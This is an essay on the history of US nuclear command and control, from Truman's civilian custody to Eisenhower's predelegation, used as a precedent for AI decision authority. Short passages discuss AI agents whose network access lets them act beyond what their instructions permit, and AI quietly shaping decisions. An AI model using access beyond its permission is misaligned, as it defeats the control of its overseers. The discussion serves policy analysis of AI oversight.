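# Nuclear command and control as a precedent for AI decision-making authority

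## How nuclear command works and what it means to give an AI authority

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, rules and equipment through which a government decides whether to use nuclear weapons, authenticates the order, sends it and carries it out. The United States and the Soviet Union built their systems during the Cold War, when each feared a surprise attack by the other. They had to decide who could order a launch, who would hold the weapons, what officers might do if national leaders were dead or out of reach, and how much of the process to leave to machines. Officials and researchers now cite those choices in arguments about how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system should be allowed to decide or do on its own, and who should control it.

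In official American documents, "nuclear command and control", or NC2, has a narrower meaning than in general use. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* defines it as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, supports and transmits the president's decision. It includes warning satellites, radars, command posts, telephone lines, procedures and trained staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports an estimate of 250 separate systems. They were not designed as a whole, and *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an accumulation of programmes that different parts of the military added over decades. A government can therefore keep software out of NC2 and still have it in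 many parts of NC3.

### From warning to launch

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, reconstructed the 30-minute case step by step in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The times below come from that paper and count from when the Russian missiles launch.

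Infrared satellites detect a missile launch in about one minute from the heat of the rocket exhaust. They relay the data to the Pentagon's war room, to the joint US-Canadian warning command (NORAD) and to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the American nuclear forces. By minute four, the warning teams must report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America: not at all, medium or high. Ground radars don't pick up the missiles in mid-flight until between minutes ten and fifteen. The radars matter because they work on different physics from the satellites, so a fault that causes a false warning on one is unlikely to cause the same false warning on the other.

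If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president between minutes four and nine and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), which draws on interviews with a former STRATCOM commander and a former Joint Staff official, distinguishes the emergency conference, where participants work out what is happening, from the decision conference, which begins once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes. The STRATCOM commander then has roughly a minute to describe the threat, set out the possible responses with their likely casualties, and recommend one. In Blair's timetable, this briefing comes before the radars have confirmed anything, so the president hears a recommendation while the evidence still rests on one kind of sensor.

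The president has until about minute 17 to decide. A military aide carries a satchel, the "football", with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can choose one of these, ask for something else, or wait. To order a strike, he tells the war room which option he wants and proves his identity with a code from a card, the "biscuit", which takes half a minute. Separate codes unlock the weapons. They travel in the launch order, an encrypted message of about 150 characters that also contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that prove the order is genuine. The war room sends the order by minute 20.

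Missile crews check the message against codes in their own safes, set the targets, unlock the missiles and turn their keys by minute 22. Each group of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and Knight-Boyle reports that the votes of two crews are enough to launch, so six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. The missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, just as the first Russian warheads begin to arrive, and cannot be recalled. Submarines fire some minutes later, and bombers take hours to reach their targets.

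Estimates of how long the president has to decide differ. Blair's timetable allows about seven minutes, analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say less than ten, Ronald Reagan wrote of six, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, arrives at two or three at best. Nobody has measured this time. Each analyst starts with half an hour and subtracts the time needed to confirm the attack and launch the missiles, so an analyst who allows more time for confirmation leaves less for the president.

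All of these estimates also assume that the president wants to launch on warning, after sensors report an attack but before a warhead has landed. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) object to that assumption in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required. They point out that American submarines would survive a first strike and that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning for deterrence. In their account, a president moves back and forth between understanding the situation and weighing responses, and a nuclear order is one possible outcome, not the default. Blair (2007) gives a darker account of a largely "quasi-automatic" process in which a country goes to war by following a checklist. I think these accounts conflict less than they seem to.

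Chambers and colleagues describe the choices open to a president, while Blair focuses on which of them the procedure makes easy. A president can be entirely free to wait and still face time pressure and a short list of strike options.

The timetable does not apply when the president calls first and no missiles are in the air. Officers then have time to ask why he is calling and to bring in advisers.

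### Always, never and under civilian control

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that every nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never detonate otherwise. War on the Rocks credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming the conflict between these two requirements the always/never dilemma. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, that civilians keep much tighter control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones. They call the result a trilemma because steps that help meet one requirement tend to make another harder to meet.

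A bomber that stands fuelled and armed can leave at once, which helps ensure that nuclear weapons are always usable when ordered ("always"). But it makes it harder to ensure that they never go off by accident or without authorization ("never"), because any fire or crash would involve a nuclear weapon. A coded lock has the opposite effect. It stops a thief from arming the bomb, but also stops a loyal crew if the code fails to reach them. Civilian control weakens "always" when only the president may give the order, since an attack that kills the president and cuts off the successors (a decapitation) could leave the surviving forces with no one to command them. Predelegation, the advance permission that President Eisenhower gave some commanders, guards against decapitation but weakens both civilian control and "never". Feaver and Geers observe that a commander with such permission must hold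 everything needed to issue a valid order, and so could make an improper one look valid to everyone below.

Some safety measures do not reduce readiness. Chambers and colleagues give the example of "one-point safe" warheads, built so that an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosive does not set off a nuclear blast. The change reduced accidents and also made the weapons more effective. Where safety and readiness conflict, governments have sometimes left more decisions to commanders and sometimes moved control back to the centre.

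The military can measure how reliably it would meet the "always" requirement. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes STRATCOM's required tests of the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. An equivalent test for "never" is hard to imagine, because years without an unauthorised launch don't rule out a small, unknown chance of one tomorrow.

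A command system can meet all three demands and still produce a disaster. Suppose a president, misled by a false alarm, gives a properly authenticated launch order. The weapons work when ordered, no one uses them without authority, and a civilian is in charge throughout. The trilemma concerns who may give an order and whether it takes effect. Whether that person has accurate information is a separate problem, and it accounts for much of the worry about AI.

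### Custody, authority, ability and influence

Arguments about who "controls" a weapon often run together four different things.

- **Custody** is physical possession of the weapon.
- **Authority** is the right to order its use.
- **Ability** is having the technical means to use it, with or without the right.
- **Influence** is the power to shape the decision of whoever has the authority.

In the American system, different people hold custody of the weapons, the authority to use them, and the ability to launch them. Missile crews have custody, but they receive the codes they need to launch only with the order. The president has sole authority, so no one else has to consent, but he has no weapon at hand and depends on the war room and the crews to act. Coded locks exist to separate custody from ability. Before such locks, custody could mean very little. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents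 Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) recounts that in late 1960 a Los Alamos staff member advised an American soldier in West Germany to shoot at the nuclear bombs on German aircraft if he ever feared they would be misused.

Influence is the hardest of these to locate because the chain of command doesn't show it. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. His description is formally right, but it does little to show how much a senior officer's advice would matter in the minutes before a launch decision. Planners have influence years earlier, when they choose the targets and write the options. Jimmy Carter complained that the book of war plans was too dense for a quick decision, and officials reduced it to a simpler set of choices, which a former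 military aide compared to a breakfast menu. A president may order something outside those choices, but planning a large new strike would take more time than a missile attack allows.

### Applying the distinction to AI

Giving an AI system authority, in the strict sense, means adopting a rule that lets it take some action without human approval. For example, a military might let a defensive system fire at incoming missiles whenever certain conditions hold. This resembles predelegation, with software in place of the commander.

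A system may also be able to act without any such permission. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through a series of steps on their own, need access to networks and accounts to be useful, and that access may let them do more than their instructions permit. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that it will be far harder to enforce prohibitions on advanced agents than to direct them towards a task. In nuclear terms, his concern is with ability, because a written prohibition on an agent is like an order that a crew could disobey, rather than a lock that prevents them from using the weapon.

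For AI, custody is mainly a question of who holds the system. A company may run a model on its own computers while a government department decides what to use it for. The company then has custody, and probably some ability to switch the model off or change it, regardless of who has authority under the contract.

The remaining category is decision support, AI that only shapes what a person sees. It collects, filters, ranks or recommends while the person formally decides. In a nuclear crisis, a clearer picture from such a system at minute nine could leave a president more of the remaining time for thought. Chambers and colleagues noted that a president under the tightest time limits would learn of an attack by voice or video call, without the visual aids that officials have for tracking a hurricane, and that the Pentagon had begun work on a better tool.

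Shanahan objects that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive. Software that sorts satellite images for conventional forces, or a language model that helps an analyst draft an assessment, can affect a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, grows worse under stress and time pressure. He also worries about people dismissing a sound machine reading in favour of instinct. He argues that decision-makers should know what part AI played in the intelligence and recommendations before them. That seems right but may not be enough, because by his own account a real crisis may leave no time to question how the software reached its answer.

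A system has a human in the loop if it cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Cortino and Murphy say the phrase rests on the premise that people remain the responsible decision-makers over lethal force, and pledges of human control over nuclear launches share that premise. In its response for a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that the phrase obscures how little human interaction many weapons in common use already involve. An approval requirement limits a system's authority and, if engineers build it in as a lock, its ability, but it does not limit the system's influence. Suppose a warning team at minute four reports high confidence because a program rated the signal a probable attack. The president still decides, and a human is in the loop at every step, but the program has helped determine what the people involved believe they are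 deciding about.

People cite the nuclear precedent because governments have a long record of working on similar questions under pressure. Feaver and Geers name three features of nuclear war that pushed leaders towards delegating authority in advance: the speed of an attack, the possibility of surprise, and technology so specialised that only trained groups could handle it. They were comparing nuclear war with cyber conflict, but all three features also come up in discussions of military AI, where a machine may act faster than a person can follow and few officials understand how it works. The nuclear record also includes evidence that AI policy mostly lacks: declassified orders, locks that engineers built and installed, false alarms traced to their causes, and decades of argument over whether civilians or soldiers should hold the weapons.

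## Civilian custody of the American bomb, 1945 to the 1960s

The United States first tried to keep nuclear weapons under civilian control by not letting the military hold them. A civilian agency held every complete American bomb until April 1951. Ten years later the armed forces held about nine in ten of the country's nuclear weapons, though the authority to use them still came from the president.

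### Truman's order and the Atomic Energy Act

President Harry Truman had little part in the orders that sent crews to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, an online history of launch authority, says that the secretary of war approved the strike order on 25 July 1945 and that Truman gave only informal, spoken assent to plans already under way. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, reported that another bomb could be ready to drop in about a week. The Army chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back that nobody was to release it "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Crews now needed an order from the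 president to drop a bomb, whereas before they could drop each new one as it became ready unless someone intervened.

Congress decided who would make and keep the bombs in peacetime when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. An earlier proposal, the May-Johnson bill, had failed after opponents attacked it as a military bill. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, considers that charge not entirely true. Supporters of the replacement bill, sponsored by Senator Brien McMahon, feared that a military programme would lead to a thoughtless arms race, bypass democracy and make work unpleasant for scientists.

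The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a state monopoly under a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC owned all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that power a bomb, and it developed, made and kept the weapons. Companies could work for the commission under contract but could not own the material they produced. By contrast, private companies own today's leading AI models.

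The monopoly also covered information. Government documents are ordinarily open until an official classifies them, but under the Act, all data on making or using atomic weapons, or on producing fissionable material, was "restricted data" from the start and stayed secret until the commission released it. Such information was later called "born secret". The rule also applied to the military. Even bomb casings were restricted data, so an airman needed a full FBI investigation before he could look at one.

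The Act let the president direct the commission, "from time to time", to deliver weapons to the armed forces, but Congress did not specify who could order an atomic attack. Because the forces could not use bombs they did not have, Truman controlled their use as long as the commission kept them. At first this made little practical difference. In 1947 the country had fissile material for 13 bombs, none of them in a usable state, and Wellerstein estimates that an attack on the Soviet Union would have taken weeks to mount.

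### The refusal of July 1948

The military had asked for some of the bombs as early as December 1946. It pressed much harder in 1948, when a Soviet-backed coup in Czechoslovakia and then the blockade of Berlin made war seem closer. In *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a 1975 study by a defence research institute, Wainstein identifies the military's two main arguments: whoever has to use a weapon should hold it, and authority over the weapons should not be split. The commission at first objected mostly on technical grounds, saying that the bombs were intricate and that the forces had few people trained to look after them.

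The two sides met Truman at the White House on 21 July. Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the meeting largely from the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, so the account comes from the winning side. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked for the entire stockpile. He argued that split custody would cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack, and that crews had to handle the bomb before they could trust it. He added that the forces could store bombs closer to where they would need them, and that their experience would help improve later designs. Lilienthal answered that the issue was civilian control, not just technical competence, and that only the president could settle it. The secretary of the Air Force then compared the bomb to goods that salesmen take on the road. Truman told him that "this isn't a military weapon" and that they had to treat it differently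 from rifles and cannon.

Truman refused the request two days later. Officially he cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. Six days before the White House meeting, he had told Forrestal more bluntly that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. Forrestal wrote in his diary that Truman had also privately cited the coming election and offered to look at the question again afterwards. The election may explain some of the timing, but not the refusal, because in April 1949, five months after winning, Truman told the commission's scientific advisers that the matter would stay decided for as long as he had anything to do with it.

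The refusal settled who held the bomb, but no document yet specified who could order its use. In May 1948 the secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, had asked for a ruling and raised the possibility that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might act on their own initiative. The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, usually called NSC-30, followed that September. It said that the military must be ready to use atomic weapons and plan accordingly, and that the president would decide on their use when he thought a decision necessary. NSC-30 advised against deciding in advance whether or when to use the bomb. It warned that a public debate would raise a moral question at the wrong moment, and that any sign of American doubt might encourage a Soviet attack.

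Wellerstein calls NSC-30 the first official document to establish the president's sole authority, but Truman approved it only tacitly, and it was not a statute. In November 1950 the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise the use of the bomb, but no such law existed.

### How the military came to hold the weapons

The first concessions were easy because early bombs held their nuclear material in a removable capsule, which crews had to insert before use. The commission could therefore hand over the rest of a bomb and keep the capsule. Wainstein considers this design the key to ending the dispute, because it let officials settle the problem one part at a time.

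In June 1950 the commission gave the military 90 sets of non-nuclear parts for training. After war broke out in Korea later that month, Truman approved storing non-nuclear parts abroad, and by the end of July 89 sets were in Britain with American bomber units. This would save time in an emergency, because aircraft would have to bring only the nuclear capsules. The military had also taken over most of the daily work. By the spring of 1950 it had 1,500 trained people and was inspecting and maintaining the bombs at the storage sites. In March 1951 Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, told a meeting with the military that the concept of AEC custody was empty.

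On 6 April 1951 Truman transferred nine complete bombs without first consulting the Atomic Energy Commission. The bombs went to Guam, and he assigned them personally to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, as his own representative. Wellerstein links the transfer to Truman's dismissal, five days later, of General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* summarises his argument that Truman made an unspoken bargain, showing support for the military while removing a general who had challenged civilian authority. The case for this depends heavily on circumstantial evidence, since an unspoken bargain would leave little direct evidence.

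The following year Truman approved a general rule, and the National Security Council's executive secretary circulated it that September as *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (Lay, 1952). The Department of Defense would hold all weapons stored outside the continental United States, and as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" might require. The commission would hold the rest, and the president would still decide on use. The military held nine complete bombs in both 1952 and 1953, but the rule set no limit on numbers, so officials could now give the military thousands more without changing it.

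Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, soon began transferring nuclear weapons to military custody. By then the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and the means to deliver them, so a delay of minutes seemed dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission estimated that an order to release weapons would reach a storage site twelve minutes after the president acted. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, objected that this assumed ideal conditions and argued for transferring all completed weapons. In June 1953 Eisenhower approved sending nuclear capsules abroad to match the non-nuclear sets already there. He approved complete weapons for Britain and Morocco in April 1954, and storage in West Germany two months later.

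For a while Eisenhower treated the largest weapons differently. In August 1955 he directed the commission to keep custody of high-yield hydrogen bombs, those above 600 kilotons by Wellerstein's account, even at military bases. The commission then had to station its own custodians there, which caused frequent problems. In June 1956 the two sides agreed that it could designate military officers as custodians, so the commission kept formal custody while soldiers guarded the bombs. In April 1956 Eisenhower had also ordered the automatic transfer of the whole stockpile in an emergency. In 1961 *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* gave the White House a short version of the commission's own history of these events, which dated the end of its concerted effort to invoke civilian control to the spring of 1956.

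Weapon designers removed the last practical obstacle to military custody when they built newer weapons as sealed units with the nuclear material inside, which left no capsule for civilians to hold back. Wellerstein lists this among the causes of the shift to military custody, along with the growing Soviet threat and a commission that fought less hard after Lilienthal left. He warns against making too much of the technology, because designers could have built weapons to suit civilian custody if officials had made it their main concern. The sealed designs resulted partly from choices officials had already made.

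Wainstein gives the number of weapons that each side held. The percentages below follow from those counts.

| Year | Held by the commission | Held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
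| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The commission had more weapons in 1959 than in any earlier year, but its share of the stockpile had fallen because most of the growth went to the military. Its holdings dipped slightly in 1958 and fell steeply only after 1959. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the military had 90 percent of more than 18,000 weapons, and the commission had roughly 1,800, less than half its 1959 total.

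Holding nuclear weapons still did not give the armed forces permission to use them. In March of that year, the National Security Council (1956) set a policy that the armed forces would integrate nuclear weapons with the rest of the arsenal but use them only as the president authorised. The same paragraph of the policy allowed for authorisation "given in advance", an option Eisenhower later used.

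### How deliberate was Truman's policy?

In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, his book on Truman, Wellerstein argues that the policy came from Truman's own revulsion at what had happened in Japan. He relies on a July 1945 journal entry in which Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one". Unlike most scholars, Wellerstein thinks Truman believed this. He argues that Truman understood only after the attack that Hiroshima was a city, and that the second bomb took him by surprise. In Wellerstein's account, that shock led to the order of 10 August and the later refusals.

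In an interview with Thomas (2026) in *Q&A*, Wellerstein adds that he has seen no evidence from the time showing that Truman saw the final strike order, although most historians assume he did. The lack of such evidence doesn't prove that nobody told him about it. Wellerstein accepts that his account is an interpretation and doesn't expect such questions to be settled.

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Peter Feaver, the political scientist behind the always/never dilemma, links the origin of tight civilian control to the Atomic Energy Act and treats the dispute of 1948 and 1949 as its first test. He distinguishes assertive control, in which civilians directly control nuclear operations, from delegative control, in which they leave more to officers. In his chronology, assertive control was breached between 1950 and 1952, gave way to delegation from 1953 and revived between 1959 and 1962.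 The revival coincided with a rise in the military's share toward 90 percent, as the table shows, but custody was no longer the only means of control. Civilians were turning to coded locks on the weapons instead.

There is strong evidence of Truman's aversion, because several people recorded it at the time and he acted on it repeatedly. There is less evidence that he had a worked-out policy. He left the question of who could order an attack unsettled for three years, and Wellerstein himself suggests that Truman may not have wanted to think about it. Truman also authorised the hydrogen bomb, and the stockpile grew under him from 13 weapons in 1947 to 832 in 1952. This growth made it harder for his successor to keep weapons built for use in an emergency away from the people who would have to use them.

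### Custody of software

No single decision ended civilian custody, and this is the point in Wellerstein's 2012 essay most relevant to other technologies. Officials made many small decisions, each with a plausible reason, such as training crews or saving hours of flying time. They kept reaffirming the president's authority, so no one ever had to defend giving up civilian control.

Wellerstein wrote about bombs, and Feaver and Geers applied the nuclear history of advance delegation of authority to cyber weapons. Extending the custody lesson to AI is therefore an inference from the history, not a conclusion these writers reached.

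The gradual shift in custody of the bomb is a good precedent for AI. A ministry might adopt an AI system to summarise reports, then let it rank them, and later let it send routine instructions, each time because people were tired of waiting for a human to do it. If the original permission covers whatever "readiness" requires, as Truman's 1952 rule did, nobody needs to approve the expansion as a whole. Dean's 1951 complaint applies too. If an oversight office has formal charge of a system but the operator's staff run, maintain and check it, the office has lost most of its control before any rule changes.

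Physical possession is harder to use as a control on AI models than on bombs, because models can be copied. The commission could count its bombs, and a bomb sent to Guam was no longer in an American storage site, whereas a model copied to a second site also remains at the first. Truman could have ordered his nine bombs home and checked that nine came back, but a government that asks for the return of a model has no comparable way to confirm that no other copy exists.

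In 1948 custody was worth fighting over because the armed forces could not drop a bomb that someone else held. But a department can use an AI model on a company's computers without possessing it, and can keep using it until the company cuts off access. Under the commission's custody, the military had no bombs until the president acted. To get the same protection with software, a government would have to withhold access by default and require a fresh decision for each new use.

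## Eisenhower's advance permission to use nuclear weapons

A March 1956 policy allowed the president to authorise the use of nuclear weapons in advance. On 18 April, President Eisenhower approved their use against aircraft attacking the United States. By the end of 1959, he had also given a few senior officers conditional permission to use them in other emergencies, including in retaliation against the Soviet Union.

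The public saw almost no documents on this predelegation until 1998, when the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, released a first batch in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*. Officials had blacked out much of the text, and parts of the detailed instructions stayed secret even after later releases.

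### What the permission covered

Eisenhower approved the main authorisation on 22 May 1957. *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020), a note on an earlier draft, describes triggers broad enough to cover a hostile attack almost anywhere. That draft ruled out using nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited their size and number to what was necessary, and required commanders to report any use to the president immediately.

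The table gives the terms of the 1957 authorisation as *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* set them out for the White House in September 1958. It also includes limits from later documents. The "Sino-Soviet bloc" meant the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

| Situation | What commanders could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Air attack on the United States | Use nuclear weapons over American territory and coastal air defence zones | Defence only |
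| Attack on the United States by sea | Use nuclear weapons in American territory and nearby international waters | Defence only |
| Major attack by the Sino-Soviet bloc on American forces abroad or at sea | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces | No strikes on Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack; agreements with host countries applied |
| Nuclear attack on the United States | Retaliate against the enemy identified as responsible | Only if commanders could not reach the president or a successor |

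The instructions required the enemy to have used nuclear weapons only when commanders were retaliating for an attack on the United States. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, gives the example of Soviet-allied armies overrunning American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons. The American commander in Europe could have responded by using nuclear weapons first. NATO plans of the time also assumed that nuclear weapons would be used early in a large European war.

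The detailed instructions, which officials revised between January 1959 and May 1960, were meant to exclude small clashes. Their examples of a serious attack included a submarine launching missiles at the United States and aircraft bombing or strafing a major American force. Overseas, the attackers had to show an "evident intention" of making such a force militarily ineffective, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Those with permission included the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven commanders had launch authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

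In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the head of Strategic Air Command that the permission lasted only until he could communicate with the president or someone empowered to act for him. He also had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required a commander who had lost contact to try all available means of finding out whether the United States had been attacked. Once he had established that communications were impossible, he could assume that it had, although a technical failure might also have caused the silence. As some protection against a mistake, he had to tell the crews of manned aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

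### Eisenhower's edits

The 1957 authorisation could not take effect until the Defense Department had written instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. This took more than two years, partly because Eisenhower kept asking for changes.

At a meeting on 27 June 1958, Eisenhower argued that delegating the decision to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he conceded that a fast attack might require more delegation. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by limiting the readers to six or seven top commanders, each of whom would certify that he had shown the text to no one else. He also agreed that commanders must respect agreements with host countries, but according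 to Lay's account of the outcome, the State Department would try to revise any agreement that impeded American forces in defending themselves.

That September, Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, spent about an hour and a half going through the next draft with him. The State Department's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray* records that Eisenhower emphatically rejected one proposed example of an attack, a submarine trying to enter an American harbour underwater. He said the Navy had other ways to deal with a submarine and compared the case to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea. He also refused wording that might permit a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union after an attack on American forces that did not threaten the continental United States.

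Eisenhower's longest objection concerned false information. He would not approve retaliation by commanders until the instructions specified how commanders would authenticate news of an attack. He recalled Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners had mistaken for real news. He also insisted on personally approving each officer who would hold this authority.

In December Eisenhower asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gray told him that they covered any attack that threatened to destroy American forces overseas, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. Eisenhower then imagined a submarine firing two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, and wondered whether the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his fleet. He also brought up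 the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that the paper set out only principles and that each commander's separate instructions would deal with such cases, but someone still had to foresee them. Eisenhower kept the paper for further study.

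*Memorandum of Conference with the President*, another State Department record, records that earlier in 1958 Eisenhower told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that the largest weapons were for "great retaliatory action", which was "not for military officers to authorize". The instructions he later approved, however, let officers authorise retaliation when they could not reach him. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been describing the normal case, in which the president was available.

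On 2 November 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles as deputy secretary. Eisenhower wanted to approve any further guidance himself, and he asked Gates to brief the commanders so that all understood "the letter and the spirit" of the instructions the same way. Burr reads the letter as an effort to avoid "giving license" to the commanders.

Burr thinks Eisenhower was very confident that his commanders would keep to the terms, but there was reason for doubt. According to Feaver and Geers, General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. The authorisation did not cover strikes on planes that had not yet attacked.

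In *Ike's Hair Trigger* (1998), which Burr calls the basic study of these decisions, the political scientist Peter Roman asked why civilian leaders willingly gave up some control and accepted more danger. Burr argues that Eisenhower could tolerate the risks because he did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction. According to a National Security Archive commentary, presidents also used the instructions to impose limits, particularly to keep a clash in Europe from automatically becoming an all-out war. That fits the 1958 edits, but it explains the wording of the permission better than the decision to give it.

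### Did the permission go further down?

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, claimed that officers of much lower rank also had authority to launch. He recalls in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that in the autumn of 1959 he was part of a task force studying nuclear command for Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific. In an extract from his book in the Green Party's *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, he says that theatre commanders had, with Eisenhower's authorisation, passed their authority to subordinates for crises in which communications failed. He adds that contact between the Pacific and Washington failed daily.

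Ellsberg's main example is the air base at Kunsan in South Korea. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (The Press, 1977) reported his description of a major there with 12 planes, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb. He gave Davies a fuller account in *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War* (2017). The base commander told Ellsberg that he would send the planes off if he thought they were in danger. The planes were supposed to circle at a meeting point and return unless they received an order to attack. Asked what the pilots would do if they heard nothing, the commander said most would probably come back, but that if one went ahead, they might as well all go.

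Ellsberg had copied thousands of pages of nuclear papers and notes, but they were lost in 1971, when a tropical storm scattered the rubbish dump where his brother had buried them. The declassified documents support part of his story. In 1977, two decades before the National Security Archive published the evidence, he said publicly that Eisenhower had delegated authority and that Kennedy and Johnson had renewed it. Lay's memorandum also shows that the 1957 authorisation allowed delegation below the theatre commanders, but no lower than the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. In September 1958 Eisenhower required his specific approval for these officers.

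A major at one air base was far below that level. Ellsberg also said he had seen a handwritten authorisation from Eisenhower to the Pacific commander, but the National Security Archive's list of the documents released in 1998 contains no such letter. The evidence for Kunsan is therefore Ellsberg's recollection of what the major believed he could do, and no known order gave him permission. The belief was still dangerous because the major had custody of the bombs and had crews ready to fly, so a mistaken idea of his authority could have had the same effect as a real order.

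### Kennedy, Johnson and "Furtherance"

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a large Russian military action might start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in force, including during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told other officials that predelegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Fourteen months later he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

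By then the instructions had a code name, "Furtherance". *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) quotes notes from Johnson's briefing in March 1964, which show some confusion about who would take over if the president could not be reached. If commanders could not reach the president or vice-president, power would pass to McNamara, although the legal order of succession put the speaker of the House ahead of him and there was no vice-president at the time.

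Johnson publicly denied the arrangement during that year's election campaign, after his opponent, Barry Goldwater, raised the subject. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

Furtherance required a more indiscriminate attack than the president would have had to order himself. The main war plan of 1964 let him strike the Soviet Union while sparing China. According to the National Security Archive (2018), under Furtherance, commanders who could not reach the president or his successors would attack the whole Sino-Soviet bloc except Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow. China would have been hit even if it had taken no part in the attack that triggered the response.

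Accounts differ on what would have triggered the full response. According to Burr's 2012 account, even a conventional or accidental attack would have been enough, but according to the 2018 account, commanders first had to confirm a nuclear detonation on American territory. The difference may come from combining two separate rules. As Bundy summarized them in 1964, the rules allowed nuclear weapons against forces attacking Americans overseas, but allowed strikes on Soviet territory only in response to an attack on the United States. A conventional attack could then have led to nuclear use without triggering the full response. This explanation is a guess, because much of the 1964 text is still secret.

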